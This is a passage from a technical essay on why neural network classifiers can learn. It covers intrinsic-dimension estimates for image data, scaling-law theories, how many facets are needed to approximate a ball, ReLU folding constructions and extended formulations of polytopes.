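They checked the method on images from BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into an image. Setting all but 10 of these numbers to zero gave pictures of dogs with an intrinsic dimension of at most 10, and the method's estimates were around 10.

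The generator also let them vary k and d separately. They trained a standard image classifier to tell basenjis from beagles in generated images of 32 by 32 pixels. As they raised the number of free inputs to the generator from 16 to 128, the classifier needed more examples to reach a given error. They then kept 128 free inputs and varied the image width from 16 to 256 pixels, which had little effect on the number of examples needed. This is good evidence that extra pixels alone don't make learning harder, although resizing an image mostly duplicates or discards existing information. Real image collections with higher estimated intrinsic dimension generally needed more examples, but there were exceptions, and Pope and colleagues concluded that intrinsic dimension was not the only relevant property.

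The estimates are uncertain. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight methods on 698 images of a sculpted face, which vary in only three ways, two in camera position and one in lighting. Six methods gave values between 3.5 and 5.9, but the other two gave 10 and 26. For images of the digit 1, seven methods gave values from 8 to 15, and one gave 85. Estimates also depend on the scale of measurement. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), estimates for the same digit rise from 8 to 13 as the neighbourhoods shrink.

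An estimator can return a plausible number even when no surface exists. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) gives the example of networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The exact solution has a symmetry but no smooth surface, so its intrinsic dimension is undefined.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found that the common estimators also underestimate the dimension by more as the true dimension grows. If the estimates for images are too low for this reason, more examples are needed than those estimates imply.

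### Whether low dimension is enough

Taking the estimates at face value, the bump rate with β = 2 gives the following requirements for an error of 0.1, ignoring constants.

| Collection | Input dimension d | Estimated k | Examples needed | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 10⁴–10⁷ | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 10⁷–10^13.5 | 50,000 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 10^13.5–10²² | about 1.3 million |

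Replacing d with k greatly reduces the number of training examples required, which for CIFAR-10 would otherwise exceed 10^1,500. But with k = 30, the number is still about 10^15.5, more than two billion times the size of ImageNet's training set. Yet Pope and colleagues list classifiers with error rates of 0.2% on MNIST, 0.6% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on ImageNet. Some record-holding classifiers also trained on other images, but even several billion extra images would not close the gap. Low dimension alone therefore can't account for the accuracy of image classifiers.

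But the gap depends heavily on the other assumptions. With k = 30, increasing β from 2 to 6 reduces the requirement to about 700,000 examples. Keeping β at 2 and setting the margin exponent γ to 3 gives the same number, if Kim, Ohn and Kim's bound holds with k in place of d. Neither β nor γ is known for photographs, so we can't tell from this calculation which explanation is right.

Some evidence supports a margin. Schulte and Rügamer describe work by Brown and colleagues (2023), who found that images from different classes seem to lie on separate surfaces, often of different dimensions. If there is a gap between those surfaces, the boundary can pass anywhere through it without adding to the average error, as it can in the corners of the square around the disc.

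Barron-type boundaries can't simply be added to this explanation, because the theorems of Caragea and colleagues and of García and Petersen require that data not concentrate on the graph of any function. Data on a smooth k-dimensional surface do concentrate this way, since near each point at least one coordinate is a function of the others. MNIST also violates this condition, because the corner pixels of its images are always blank. A theorem that covered both Barron-type boundaries and low-dimensional data would need to describe the boundary in coordinates on the surface.

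### Scaling laws as evidence

A different test of low dimension comes from neural scaling laws, the observation that a network's loss, a measure of its error, often falls as a power of the number of parameters or examples. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, tried to derive the power from k. Suppose a network with W parameters divides the surface into W cells of side s, so that W is about s^(−k). Within each cell, a ReLU network can match a smooth function to within about s² by a linear one. The squared error is then about s⁴, so

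loss ∝ W^(−p), with p ≈ 4/k.

A ReLU network can have many more linear pieces than parameters, but Sharma and Kaplan argued that only W of those pieces can adjust independently. Their derivation therefore allows no gain from a compressive representation. They treated 4/k as a lower limit on p, because a function with special structure can be easier to learn.

The prediction worked well when networks learned to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 inputs, but less well for language models. The published exponent of 0.076 implies k ≈ 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a k of at least 90, which is consistent with the lower limit but far from equality. Bahri and colleagues extended the theory to the number of examples and found no clear match between exponents and estimated dimensions on standard image collections. Merging classes left the exponents unchanged, while changing the images or adding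 noise had a strong effect. This suggests that the exponents depend more on the inputs than on the labels, even if k does not determine them.

The measurements of k, which Sharma and Kaplan took from the last hidden layer of each network, are also open to doubt. Schulte and Rügamer proved that the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next in most architectures, yet the usual estimates rise in the early layers. They concluded that such estimates do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms.

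Recent papers disagree about the theory's value. It fares best where k is known independently. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), networks replace computationally intensive calculations in particle physics, k equals the number of degrees of freedom in the interaction, and the predicted exponent holds as a lower limit. For language, *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) calls Sharma and Kaplan's explanation simple and convincing, while *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) considers it unclear how such theories apply to language models.

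Inferring k from the exponents gives inconsistent results. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses 2/p instead of 4/p and obtains 26.3 from one well-known fit for language models and about 5.7 from another. It attributes the difference to insufficient training in the earlier experiments. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced the disagreement between the two fits by including or excluding the parameters that turn words into vectors. They also found that an exponent can appear less than half its true size if the part of the loss that no model can remove is left out.

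Scaling laws can also arise without a smooth surface. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small networks, similar to language models, to predict random walks on a random graph of about 8,000 points. The inputs were sequences of discrete symbols with no power laws in their statistics, but the loss still fell as a power of both the number of parameters and the amount of data. Real language may not provide a smooth surface either. Statistical tests in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reject the hypothesis that the vectors language models assign to tokens (words or pieces of words) lie on one.

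Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent for the amount of training data without using k. With more data, a model can detect weaker correlations between distant words, and so use a longer stretch of preceding text. The exponent depends on how quickly those correlations weaken with distance and how much the extra text reduces uncertainty about the next word. Predictions from these two measured quantities closely matched the learning curves of networks trained on short stories and Wikipedia articles. The theory assumes that a network quickly learns to use the stretch of text where it can detect correlations. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which would face the curse of dimensionality as the text grows longer.

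## The 2017 argument from the number of flat pieces

An and colleagues began with one of the simplest boundaries, a sphere, which d + 1 numbers describe completely. They asked how many facets a classifier's boundary needs to approximate it.

### The facet formula

In counting facets, they leave out any that the others already cover. For a convex region, this count has a direct counterpart in the classifier. A polytope is a bounded convex region with flat facets, the equivalent of a convex polygon in any number of dimensions. A classifier can represent one with the score

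f(x) = max(w₁·x + b₁, …, w_m·x + b_m),

placing an input inside the region when f(x) ≤ 0. Each term describes one halfspace, so m terms give m facets if none is redundant. Each facet then has its own d weights and one constant, or d + 1 parameters.

By a 1994 theorem of Gordon, Meyer and Reisner, some polytope with n facets encloses the unit ball with a volume error of at most Cd/n^(2/(d−1)), once n is large enough. The constant C does not depend on d. Solving for n, An and colleagues found that

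(Cd/ε)^((d−1)/2)

facets are enough for a volume error of ε.

The curvature of the sphere explains this formula. Suppose the centre of a facet touches the sphere and the facet extends a distance w in every direction. Its edge is then about w²/2 above the sphere. Covering the whole sphere takes roughly (1/w)^(d−1) such facets. Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so a relative error of w² in the radius causes an error of about d·w² in volume. To keep this below ε, w² must be about ε/d, which gives (d/ε)^((d−1)/2) facets, apart from constants. With C = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10^6,890 facets for the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image.

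An and colleagues then extended the formula to all convex regions, using an inequality showing that the ball is the hardest convex region to enclose with a given number of facets. They concluded that a general convex boundary, simple or complex, requires exponentially high resolution.

### Enough facets and necessary facets

The 1994 theorem gives a sufficient number of facets, but some regions need far fewer. A cube, for example, has only 2d facets. The same can be true of a smooth region. Gorodzha and colleagues construct one, curved everywhere, that lies inside a cube and fills all but at most 1/(d + 1) of it. The cube therefore encloses this region with a volume error of at most 1/d. In 64 dimensions, 128 facets bring the error below 1.6%. The region's curvature matters only at smaller errors. By a theorem of Ludwig, the number of facets needed for any fixed region of this kind eventually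 grows as ε^(−(d−1)/2) as the error ε shrinks.

The inequality that makes the ball the hardest case is not exactly true either. The smallest triangle around a square has twice the square's area, an error of 100%, while an equilateral triangle encloses a disc with an error of only 65%. Gorodzha and colleagues cite a proof by Hoehner that the same reversal occurs in every dimension up to seven, for polytopes with the fewest possible facets. This barely weakens the 2017 formula as an upper limit, because a covering theorem by Arya, da Fonseca and Mount gives an expression of the same form for every convex region, with a different constant C.

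For the sphere itself, the argument still needs a lower bound. Gordon, Reisner and Schütt (1997) proved one of the right form in *Umbrellas and polytopal approximation of the euclidean ball*. If a polytope inside the ball has n vertices, or corners, its volume error is at least a constant times d/n^(2/(d−1)) for large enough n. But this bound depends on the number of vertices instead of facets, and by their rough estimate, a good polytope of this kind has about d^(d/2) times as many facets as vertices.

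Hoehner, Schütt and Werner (2025), in *Approximation of the Euclidean ball by polytopes with a fixed number of k-faces*, proved a bound that fits the 2017 setting. Any polytope that encloses the ball and has M facets has a volume error of at least about

(d/8) · M^(−2/(d−1)).

So An and colleagues were right that a sphere needs exponentially many facets, and their formula has the right form for polytopes that enclose it. In 64 dimensions, an error of 0.25 requires at least 10⁴⁸ facets, while the 2017 formula with C = 1 gives about 10⁷⁶. C is unspecified, and doubling it in 64 dimensions multiplies the number of facets by three billion.

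### Boundaries that cross the sphere

A classifier need not enclose the true region completely. If the square around the unit disc is shrunk until half of each side lies inside the disc, its volume error falls from 27% to 18%. The square now misses four thin slivers of the disc, but the area of its protruding corners has fallen by more than the area of the slivers.

This saving grows with the dimension. In high dimensions, most of a facet's area is near its edge, where its height above the sphere is almost constant. Moving every facet inward by that height removes most of the error. Kur (2017), in *Approximation of the Euclidean ball by polytopes with a restricted number of facets*, applied this idea to a random polytope, the intersection of many slabs in random directions. Each slab is slightly narrower than the ball and is bounded by two parallel facets. When N is at least 10^d, some polytope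 with N facets built this way has a volume error of at most a constant times N^(−2/(d−1)).

The factor d has disappeared, and a lower bound proved by Ludwig, Schütt and Werner in 2006 shows that no polytope can improve on this by more than a constant factor. At a fixed error, the number of facets needed is therefore exp(Θ(d)), where Θ(d) means between two constant multiples of d. Enclosing polytopes need roughly d^(d/2) facets, which grows faster. Kur also noted that if the number of facets grows more slowly than every exponential in d, even the best polytope's error approaches 100%.

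Gorodzha and colleagues derived an explicit minimum that also holds for moderate dimensions. Their proof starts from the best polytope with a given number of facets. Each facet must have half its area inside the ball, since otherwise moving it slightly in or out would reduce the error. A facet at distance h from the centre therefore has at most twice the area of the ball's cross-section there. That cross-section has radius √(1 − h²), so its area is proportional to (1 − h²)^((d−1)/2), which is tiny in high dimensions unless h is close to zero.

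But the facets can't all be close to the centre. The polytope's volume is 1/d times the sum, over its facets, of area times distance from the centre. This volume must be at least 1 − ε times the ball's, while the proof shows that the total surface area is at most 1 + ε times the ball's. The average distance of the facets, weighted by area, is therefore at least (1 − ε)/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.25 this is 0.6, and the ball's cross-section at that distance has radius 0.8. In 64 dimensions, the area of this cross-section is less than a millionth of the central one's, so the polytope needs at least 1.6 × 10⁷ facets. At this error, the minimum grows roughly as 1.25^d.

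### Describing a ball by its corners

A polytope is also the set of all weighted averages of its vertices, so a list of vertices describes it as completely as a list of facets does. Gorodzha and colleagues proved that a polytope needs only exp(Θ(√d)) vertices to approximate a ball at a fixed volume error, provided the vertices may lie outside the ball. If they must all lie inside it, the number rises to exp(Θ(d log d)).

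Their construction places two opposite vertices along each of a set of random directions, all at the same distance from the centre. This distance is set so that the polytope has the same volume as the ball on average. It grows as d^(1/4), so in high dimensions the vertices stick out far beyond the ball. These spikes contain very little volume. Each facet is a simplex with d vertices, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. Each point on the facet is a weighted average of these vertices, and it is close to one of them only if that vertex has most of the weight. The fraction of the facet on which a given vertex has a weight of at least t is (1 − t)^(d−1). For d = 64 and t = 1/2, this is about 10^(−19).

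The spikes explain why distant vertices do no harm, but not why so few of them are enough. To explain the small number, Gorodzha and colleagues compare how facets and vertices set the position of the boundary. Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so the volume error is small only if the boundary's distance from the centre is accurate to a relative error of about 1/d in most directions.

When facets describe the polytope, a ray from the centre reaches the boundary at the first facet it meets. If the facets are random and equally far from the centre, this is the facet that faces most nearly in the ray's direction. The distance to the boundary therefore depends on the maximum of many random numbers. With M facets, its relative variation between directions is about 1/log M. With exp(√d) facets, the variation is about 1/√d, which is much too large. Reducing it to 1/d requires exponentially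 many facets in d.

When the polytope is given by its vertices, a point on the boundary is an average of d vertices, and averaging evens out the randomness in their positions. The typical relative variation in distance is then about ε/d, even though the number of vertices is only exponential in √d.

Gorodzha and colleagues estimated how many random vertices or random facets a polytope needs to approximate a ball, choosing the best scale for each polytope. They calculated the expected errors from formulas because the polytopes are too large to build. The table compares their estimates for a volume error of 0.25 with their proven minimum and the 2017 formula.

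| Dimension d | Random vertices | Random facets | Proven minimum number of facets | 2017 formula, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58 | 50 | 6 | 64 |
| 8 | 810 | 1,204 | 21 | 1.9 × 10⁵ |
| 32 | 6.8 × 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 8,900 | 4.6 × 10³² |
| 64 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 7.2 × 10⁷⁵ |

In four dimensions, reaching a given error takes slightly fewer facets than vertices. In 64 dimensions, 12 billion vertices achieve the same error as 3 × 10²¹ facets. Neither number is a proven minimum, because a more regular arrangement might need fewer. The minimum number of facets in 64 dimensions could be anywhere between about 10⁷ and 10²¹. The 2017 formula gives a much larger number because it applies to polytopes that enclose the ball, and because C = 1 is only a guess at its constant.

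The comparison is reversed for a cube. It has 2d facets, but Gorodzha and colleagues proved that any polytope close to it in volume needs exponentially many vertices, wherever they lie. A ball is therefore harder than a cube to describe by facets but easier to describe by vertices, so neither count measures how complicated a boundary is in itself.

### The effect of Gaussian inputs

The number of facets needed also depends on how errors in different regions are weighted. De and colleagues proved that, for the ball that contains half of all standard Gaussian inputs, 2^(Θ(√d)) halfspaces are necessary and sufficient at a sufficiently small fixed Gaussian error.

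The difference from volume error fits the explanation based on maxima. A Gaussian input typically lies about √d from the centre, with a spread of about 0.7 in any high dimension. Putting most inputs on the correct side therefore requires a relative accuracy of about 1/√d in the boundary's radius, rather than the 1/d needed for a small volume error. Random facets reach the 1/√d accuracy once log M is of order √d.

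The lower bound uses total convex influence, which measures how strongly a region's Gaussian probability depends on all directions together. De and colleagues proved that an intersection of s halfspaces has total influence of at most order log s. The ball has total influence of order √d, and a close approximation to it must have influence of the same order, so an intersection of s halfspaces can closely approximate the ball only if log s is at least of order √d.

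Even a boundary made of facets may be approximated with far fewer of them. The d-dimensional counterpart of the square on its corner, |x₁| + … + |x_d| ≤ c·d, has 2^d facets. With c = √(2/π), it contains about half of all Gaussian inputs. De and colleagues first tried to prove that approximating it takes nearly 2^d halfspaces, but found that 2^(O(d^(3/4))) are enough. Their approximation replaces the full sum with many partial sums, each over a small random set of coordinates, and accepts an input if every partial sum is below a threshold. Checking a partial sum over m coordinates takes only 2^m halfspaces. The method works because few Gaussian inputs have a full sum very close to c·d.

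### From facets to parameters and examples

Approximating the sphere requires a number of facets exponential in d for volume error and in √d for Gaussian error. A classifier doesn't necessarily need that many parameters, because the facets of a ReLU network share weights. It would if each facet had its own weights, as in the maximum formula. A result in the 2017 paper shows how much difference sharing can make.

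An and colleagues considered networks with one hidden layer of m units. Each unit bends the score along one flat surface, and for m ≥ d these surfaces divide the input space into at most m^d/(d − 1)! pieces. The boundary has at most one facet in each piece. To produce (Cd/ε)^((d−1)/2) facets, the network therefore needs at least about

√(Cd/ε) · (d − 1)/2.718

units. With d = 64, ε = 0.25 and C = 1, this is only about 370 units with 24,000 parameters, for 10⁷⁶ facets. The calculation doesn't prove that 370 units can approximate the sphere, but it does mean that the number of facets alone can't rule them out. The paper's deep network approximates the sphere with a number of units of order d log(d/ε).

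A polytope can also be described by its vertices, which take d numbers each to store. Gorodzha and colleagues cite a theorem on random polytopes which suggests that theirs, with exp(O(√d)) vertices, have roughly d^(d/4) facets, many more than the exp(Θ(d)) facets a ball requires. Yet listing the vertices of their polytopes gives a much shorter description than the ball's polytope has.

The exponent in the 2017 formula, (d − 1)/2, is the same as in the number of independent bumps on a surface with smoothness β = 2. Both are counts of patches small enough for a curved surface to look nearly flat. But the bumps are independent, while the sphere's centre and radius determine every patch on it. The formula gives only the number of patches, not whether they are independent.

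Some families of convex regions do need very many parameters, but the proof relies on the number of regions rather than the number of facets. De and colleagues use a result from Klivans and colleagues that there are 2^(2^(Ω(√d))) convex regions, any two of which disagree on at least a fixed fraction of Gaussian inputs. Any representation that can closely approximate all of these regions needs at least 2^(Ω(√d)) bits, whether it uses facets, vertices or anything else.

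The 2017 paper has no theorem that supports its claim about training examples, but a short argument establishes the claim for one kind of learner. Suppose the true region is convex and all labels are correct. Then a single halfspace can exclude any negative example while keeping all the positive ones. A learner that adds a facet only when it needs one to exclude a negative example will never have more facets than negative examples. In 64 dimensions, a polytope needs at least 1.6 × 10⁷ facets to approximate a ball with a volume error of 0.25, so this learner needs at least that many examples. A learner restricted to spherical boundaries has to estimate only 65 numbers, which are the 64 coordinates of the center and the radius.

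## Describing many flat pieces with few parameters by folding

A ReLU network can place one flat piece and repeat it many times, so it doesn't need separate weights for each copy. An and colleagues achieve this by folding the input space. A sheet of paper that is folded several times and cut once has many cuts when opened, all determined by that single cut. In the plane, the same idea turns a single line segment into a regular polygon around the unit circle.

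### Folding the plane

The network first replaces a point (x, y) with (|x|, |y|), which folds the plane onto a quarter of itself, a wedge of 90°. It then turns this wedge clockwise by 45°, so that half of it lies below the horizontal axis, and takes the absolute value of the second coordinate to fold the lower half onto the upper one. That leaves a wedge of 45°. Turning by 22.5° and folding again leaves a wedge of 22.5°, and each further round halves the angle. A round that turns by an angle θ moves a point (u, v) to

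(u cos θ + v sin θ, |v cos θ − u sin θ|).

None of these steps changes a point's distance from the origin. After the last fold, the output unit computes how far the point lies along the centre line of the wedge and compares it with 1. In a narrow wedge, this length nearly equals the distance from the origin. The points where it equals 1 form one segment across the wedge, and unfolding copies that segment into every other wedge around the circle.

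The first fold takes four units, two for each absolute value. Each later fold takes three units. Two compute the absolute value, and one passes on the first coordinate, which is never negative. A network with k layers, including the output, therefore has 3k − 1 units and a boundary with 2^k sides. (In this section, k is the number of layers, not the intrinsic dimension.) With k = 2, the boundary is the square on its corner. With k = 5, 14 units produce 32 sides.

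The point (−0.6, −0.8) lies on the unit circle. The first fold moves it to (0.6, 0.8), at an angle of 53.1°. The next three folds bring the angle to 8.1°, 14.4° and 3.1°. The final wedge is 11.25° wide and its centre line is at 5.6°, so the output unit computes a length of cos 2.5°, or 0.999, which correctly places the point just inside the polygon.

The polygon lies between the unit circle and a circle of radius 1/cos(π/2^k), so its area error is at most tan²(π/2^k), or 0.97% for k = 5. The true error is smaller because only the corners reach the outer circle. A regular polygon with n sides around the unit circle has area n·tan(π/n), which is 0.32% too large for 32 sides. Three more units double the number of sides and divide the error by about four. The 2017 paper states the recursion correctly, but its formulas for the individual units in later layers do not perform the rotations.

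### From a circle to a ball

Pythagoras' theorem extends the method to more dimensions. One copy of the network, without the final comparison, estimates the length of (x₁, x₂). A second copy takes this estimate and x₃ as inputs and estimates the length of (x₁, x₂, x₃). After d − 1 copies, the network has an estimate of ‖x‖ to compare with 1.

Each copy computes a length between cos θ and 1 times the true length, where θ = π/2^k. The boundary therefore lies between the unit sphere and a sphere of radius 1/(cos θ)^(d−1), and the volume error is less than about d(d − 1)θ²/2. Since each extra layer halves θ, k only has to grow logarithmically with d and 1/ε. The total number of units, (d − 1)(3k − 1), is of order d log(d/ε).

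For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the paper's formula, which allows fractional k, gives about 3,200 units. Rounding k up to 12 gives 3,465. Each unit has at most five parameters, so the network has at most about 17,000 parameters. Each copy after the first multiplies the number of facets by 2^(k−1), because it adds 2^(k−2) pieces for each sign of the new coordinate. The boundary therefore has 2^k × 2^((k−1)(d−2)) facets, or about 10³²⁸.

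*On Polyhedral Approximations of the Second-Order Cone* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2001) had already used the fold to solve optimisation problems with constraints of the form ‖y‖ ≤ t. Software for linear programs, whose constraints are all linear inequalities, routinely handled hundreds of thousands of variables, while software for the original problems managed only a few thousand. But replacing the constraint directly with linear inequalities takes at least roughly e^(d/8) of them in d dimensions, even if the radius is allowed to be wrong by a factor of two. In 1,024 dimensions, that is about 10⁵⁵ inequalities, whereas folding keeps the error in the radius below one part in a million with 23,758 inequalities and 10,899 extra variables.

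Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also combined the coordinates more efficiently. They paired them, then paired the resulting lengths, and repeated this until one length remained. An error then passes through only about log₂ d rounds before reaching the output, instead of up to d − 1. With this arrangement, the network for d = 100 and ε = 0.01 still needs 99 copies, but k = 10 is enough. The number of units falls from 3,465 to 2,871, and the number of layers from 1,188 to about 70.

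### What one hidden layer can do

A network with one hidden layer cannot fold repeatedly. Its boundary has at most one facet in each region between the flat surfaces where its m units bend the score. In the plane, these surfaces are lines. The m-th line crosses at most m − 1 others, which cut it into at most m pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. So m lines create at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions. In d dimensions, the same reasoning gives a maximum of

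C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m. As long as m is no larger than d, this sum equals 2^m, and every new unit doubles it. For a fixed d, it eventually grows only as m^d.

A network may not reach this upper bound. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) points out that earlier counts of this kind covered more than the boundary, and so gave only upper bounds. In the plane, An and colleagues guarantee only that m units can produce 2m − 1 segments. But the upper bound still proves that folding needs fewer units when the number of sides is large. For a polygon with 32 sides, it shows only that a single layer requires at least 8 hidden units, which is fewer than the 13 that folding uses. With about a million sides (2²⁰), a single layer requires at least 1,448, while folding uses 58.

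For the ball with d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the 2017 formula with C = 1 gives 10¹⁹⁸ facets. A single layer needs about 3,600 units to produce that many, only slightly more than the deep network's 3,200. At this size, the advantage of depth in the paper's comparison comes almost entirely from the number of parameters per unit, which is at most 5 in the deep network and 101 in the shallow one. The difference in the number of units becomes large only at higher accuracy. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound for the shallow network is about 364,000 units, while the deep network has about 5,200.

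The shallow bound also relies on the number of facets of a polytope that encloses the ball. Kur's construction shows that exp(Θ(d)) facets are enough for a fixed error if the boundary may cross the sphere. The cap then requires only on the order of d units, which is below the deep network's d log d. Counting facets therefore can't show that shallow networks have more trouble than deep ones as the ball's dimension grows.

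In fact, a shallow network can approximate the ball too. The condition ‖x‖² ≤ 1 involves a sum of squares, one for each coordinate, so the network can approximate each square separately and add the results. Divide the interval from −1 to 1 into segments of width h, and replace the curve x_i² on each segment with the straight line between its ends. The line lies above the curve by at most h²/4, so the sum over all coordinates exceeds ‖x‖² by at most dh²/4. This shifts the boundary inwards by at most about dh²/8, which causes a volume error of at most about d²h²/8. Setting that equal to ε gives d/√(2ε) segments for each coordinate. Since each segment takes about one unit, the whole network has about

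d²/√(2ε)

units, or 71,000 in the example. It could use fewer, because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume has every coordinate within a few multiples of 1/√d of zero. With wide segments elsewhere, the number of units grows roughly as d^1.5 instead of d².

| Description of the ball, d = 100, ε = 0.01 | Facets or units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate facets, 2017 formula with C = 1 | 10¹⁹⁸ facets | 10²⁰⁰ |
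| One hidden layer, minimum from the cap | 3,600 units | 368,000 if every unit uses all coordinates |
| One hidden layer, sum of squares | 71,000 units | 212,000 |
| Folding in a chain | 3,465 units | at most 17,000 |
| Folding in a tree | 2,871 units | at most 14,000 |
| Centre and radius | none | 101 |

The sum of squares uses 20 times as many units as the cap requires. But each unit takes only one coordinate as input and so has at most three parameters. The total is therefore smaller than the parameter count An and colleagues calculated for a shallow network, which means their count is not a lower limit. The exponential gap in the table is between listing the facets and using a network, whether shallow or deep. Depth reduces the number of parameters by a further factor of about 12.

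### Which boundaries have short descriptions

Folding works for the circle because the two halves of every wedge are mirror images. To study which shapes with many facets have short descriptions, optimisation researchers use a more general tool, the extended formulation, which describes a polytope as the projection, or shadow, of another polytope in more dimensions. *Extended formulations for polygons* (Fiorini, Rothvoß and Tiwary, 2011) gives the example of a regular octagon, which has eight sides but is the shadow of a distorted cube with six faces. A point belongs to the shadow if some choice of the extra coordinates satisfies all the inequalities of the higher-dimensional polytope, which a linear program can check.

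The extension complexity of a polytope is the smallest number of facets of any polytope that projects onto it. A list of the polytope's facets is already an extended formulation, with no extra coordinates. A list of its N vertices also gives one, because every point in the polytope is a weighted average of the vertices. The weights are the extra coordinates, and the only inequalities needed are that none of the N weights is negative. So the d-dimensional cube, which has 2d facets, and the d-dimensional counterpart of the square on its corner, which has 2d vertices, both have extension complexity at most 2d.

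An extended formulation can also reverse a fold. Kaibel and Pashkovich (2010), in *Constructing Extended Formulations from Reflection Relations*, start with a small piece of the shape and add all the points between each point of the piece and its mirror image. Each reflection adds one variable and two inequalities, and can double the number of facets. A regular polygon with m sides needs only 2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 2 inequalities, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so 32 sides need 12 inequalities and about a million sides need 42.

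The method also works for shapes that are far from round. The permutahedron is the polytope whose vertices are all the orderings of the numbers 1 to n. For n = 20 it has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ vertices and 1,048,574 facets. Swapping two coordinates if they are in the wrong order is a fold. A fixed sequence of these folds can sort any list, so it takes every vertex to the same one. Bubble sort does this for 20 numbers with 190 comparisons of neighbours, which gives an extended formulation with 380 inequalities. The best sorting sequences reduce the number of inequalities to order n log n.

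A typical polygon does not compress like this. Fiorini and colleagues proved that a polygon with n vertices in generic position has extension complexity at least √(2n), which for a million vertices is about 1,400 instead of 42. Generic means that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients links the 2n coordinates of the vertices. A polytope with q facets has at most q − 1 dimensions, so q² numbers are enough to describe it. These numbers determine all 2n coordinates, so q² must be at least 2n. An extended formulation of a generic polygon may therefore have fewer inequalities than the polygon has sides, but it still needs at least 2n parameters.

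Similar limits apply to approximations. A polytope with q facets has at most 2^q vertices, and its shadow cannot have more. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed that a polytope whose boundary stays within a relative distance ε of the sphere has at least e^(c·d·log(1/ε)) vertices, for some constant c. Any extended formulation this accurate therefore needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) inequalities, so their fold is the best possible up to a constant factor.

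The ball is an unusually easy convex region to describe. Barvinok and Veomett (2006), in *The Computational Complexity of Convex Bodies*, asked whether some symmetric convex region has no short extended formulation even if the approximation may be wrong by a factor of two. Litvak, Rudelson and Tomczak-Jaegermann (2012), in *On approximations by projections of polytopes with few facets*, proved that such regions exist and require exponentially many facets in d. Their examples are polytopes with many random vertices. Two such polytopes almost always differ greatly, so there are too many of them for short descriptions to cover, as with the patterns of bumps. The error in this theorem, however, is how much one region has to grow to contain the other. A thin spike can make that error large while adding almost no volume, so the theorem does not rule out short descriptions with a small volume error.

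### Networks that subtract

The support function of a polytope P connects these results to neural networks. Its value at an input x is

f_P(x) = max (p·x), over all points p in P.

The maximum always occurs at a vertex, so f_P is the maximum formula of the 2017 paper with one term for each vertex and no constants. If P contains the origin, the boundary where f_P(x) = 1 has one facet for every vertex of P other than the origin. A small network that computes f_P can therefore describe a boundary with many facets.

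In *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, Hertrich and Loho (2024) studied how small such a network can be. Each unit in their networks outputs the larger of two weighted sums, and three ReLU units can replace it. They first considered input-convex networks, in which the weights between hidden units can't be negative. Any such network for f_P yields an extended formulation. Each unit becomes a new variable that must be at least as large as both of its sums. The variable may exceed the larger sum, but the excess can't lower the output because no later weight is negative. The smallest output that satisfies all the inequalities is therefore the correct one. Each unit contributes two inequalities, so an input-convex network needs at least half as many units as the extension complexity of P.

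Matching is the problem of pairing up n points to maximize the total weight of the pairs. A fast algorithm for it has existed since 1965, but Rothvoß proved that the corresponding polytope has exponential extension complexity. Every input-convex network that computes the maximum total weight therefore has at least 2^(Ω(n)) units. Hertrich and Loho extended this result to networks that may overestimate the maximum by a factor of up to 1 + ε, and their lower bound is 2^(Ω(min(n, 1/ε))). For a fixed ε, this bound stops growing once n exceeds 1/ε.

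Ordinary networks can also subtract. Hertrich and Loho showed that any such network computes the difference between two functions, each computable by an input-convex network of the same size. They therefore defined the virtual extension complexity of P as the smallest total extension complexity of two polytopes whose support functions differ by f_P. This complexity is at most four times the number of units in any network for f_P. They knew of no polytope for which subtraction made the description shorter.

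In *Two Linear Programs Are Better Than One*, Black, Hertrich and colleagues (October 2026) found polytopes for which a network can be exponentially smaller than any extended formulation. Each polytope is defined on an even number n of points, with a possible link between every two. Each of its vertices represents a set of links that leaves at least one connected group with an odd number of points. Every extended formulation of this polytope needs 2^(Ω(n)) inequalities, but a network with O(n⁸) units computes its support function. For n = 20, the input has 190 coordinates, and the boundary f_P(x) = 1 has more than 10⁵¹ facets.

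The network works by finding the cheapest way to cut off an odd number of points. The inputs are the weights of the links, with negative weights replaced by zero, and the answer is the total weight minus the cost of this cut. For each point v, the network computes the cost of separating v from every other point, which takes O(n⁶) units for each pair by an earlier construction. It then sorts the n − 1 costs from smallest to largest and calculates

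first − second + third − … + last.

The smallest result over all v is the weight of the lightest odd cut. For example, with four points and a weight of 1 on every link, the lightest cut separating any two points has weight 3, so the sum is 3 − 3 + 3 = 3, which is the weight of the cut that isolates one point. An input-convex network lacks the minus signs in this formula.

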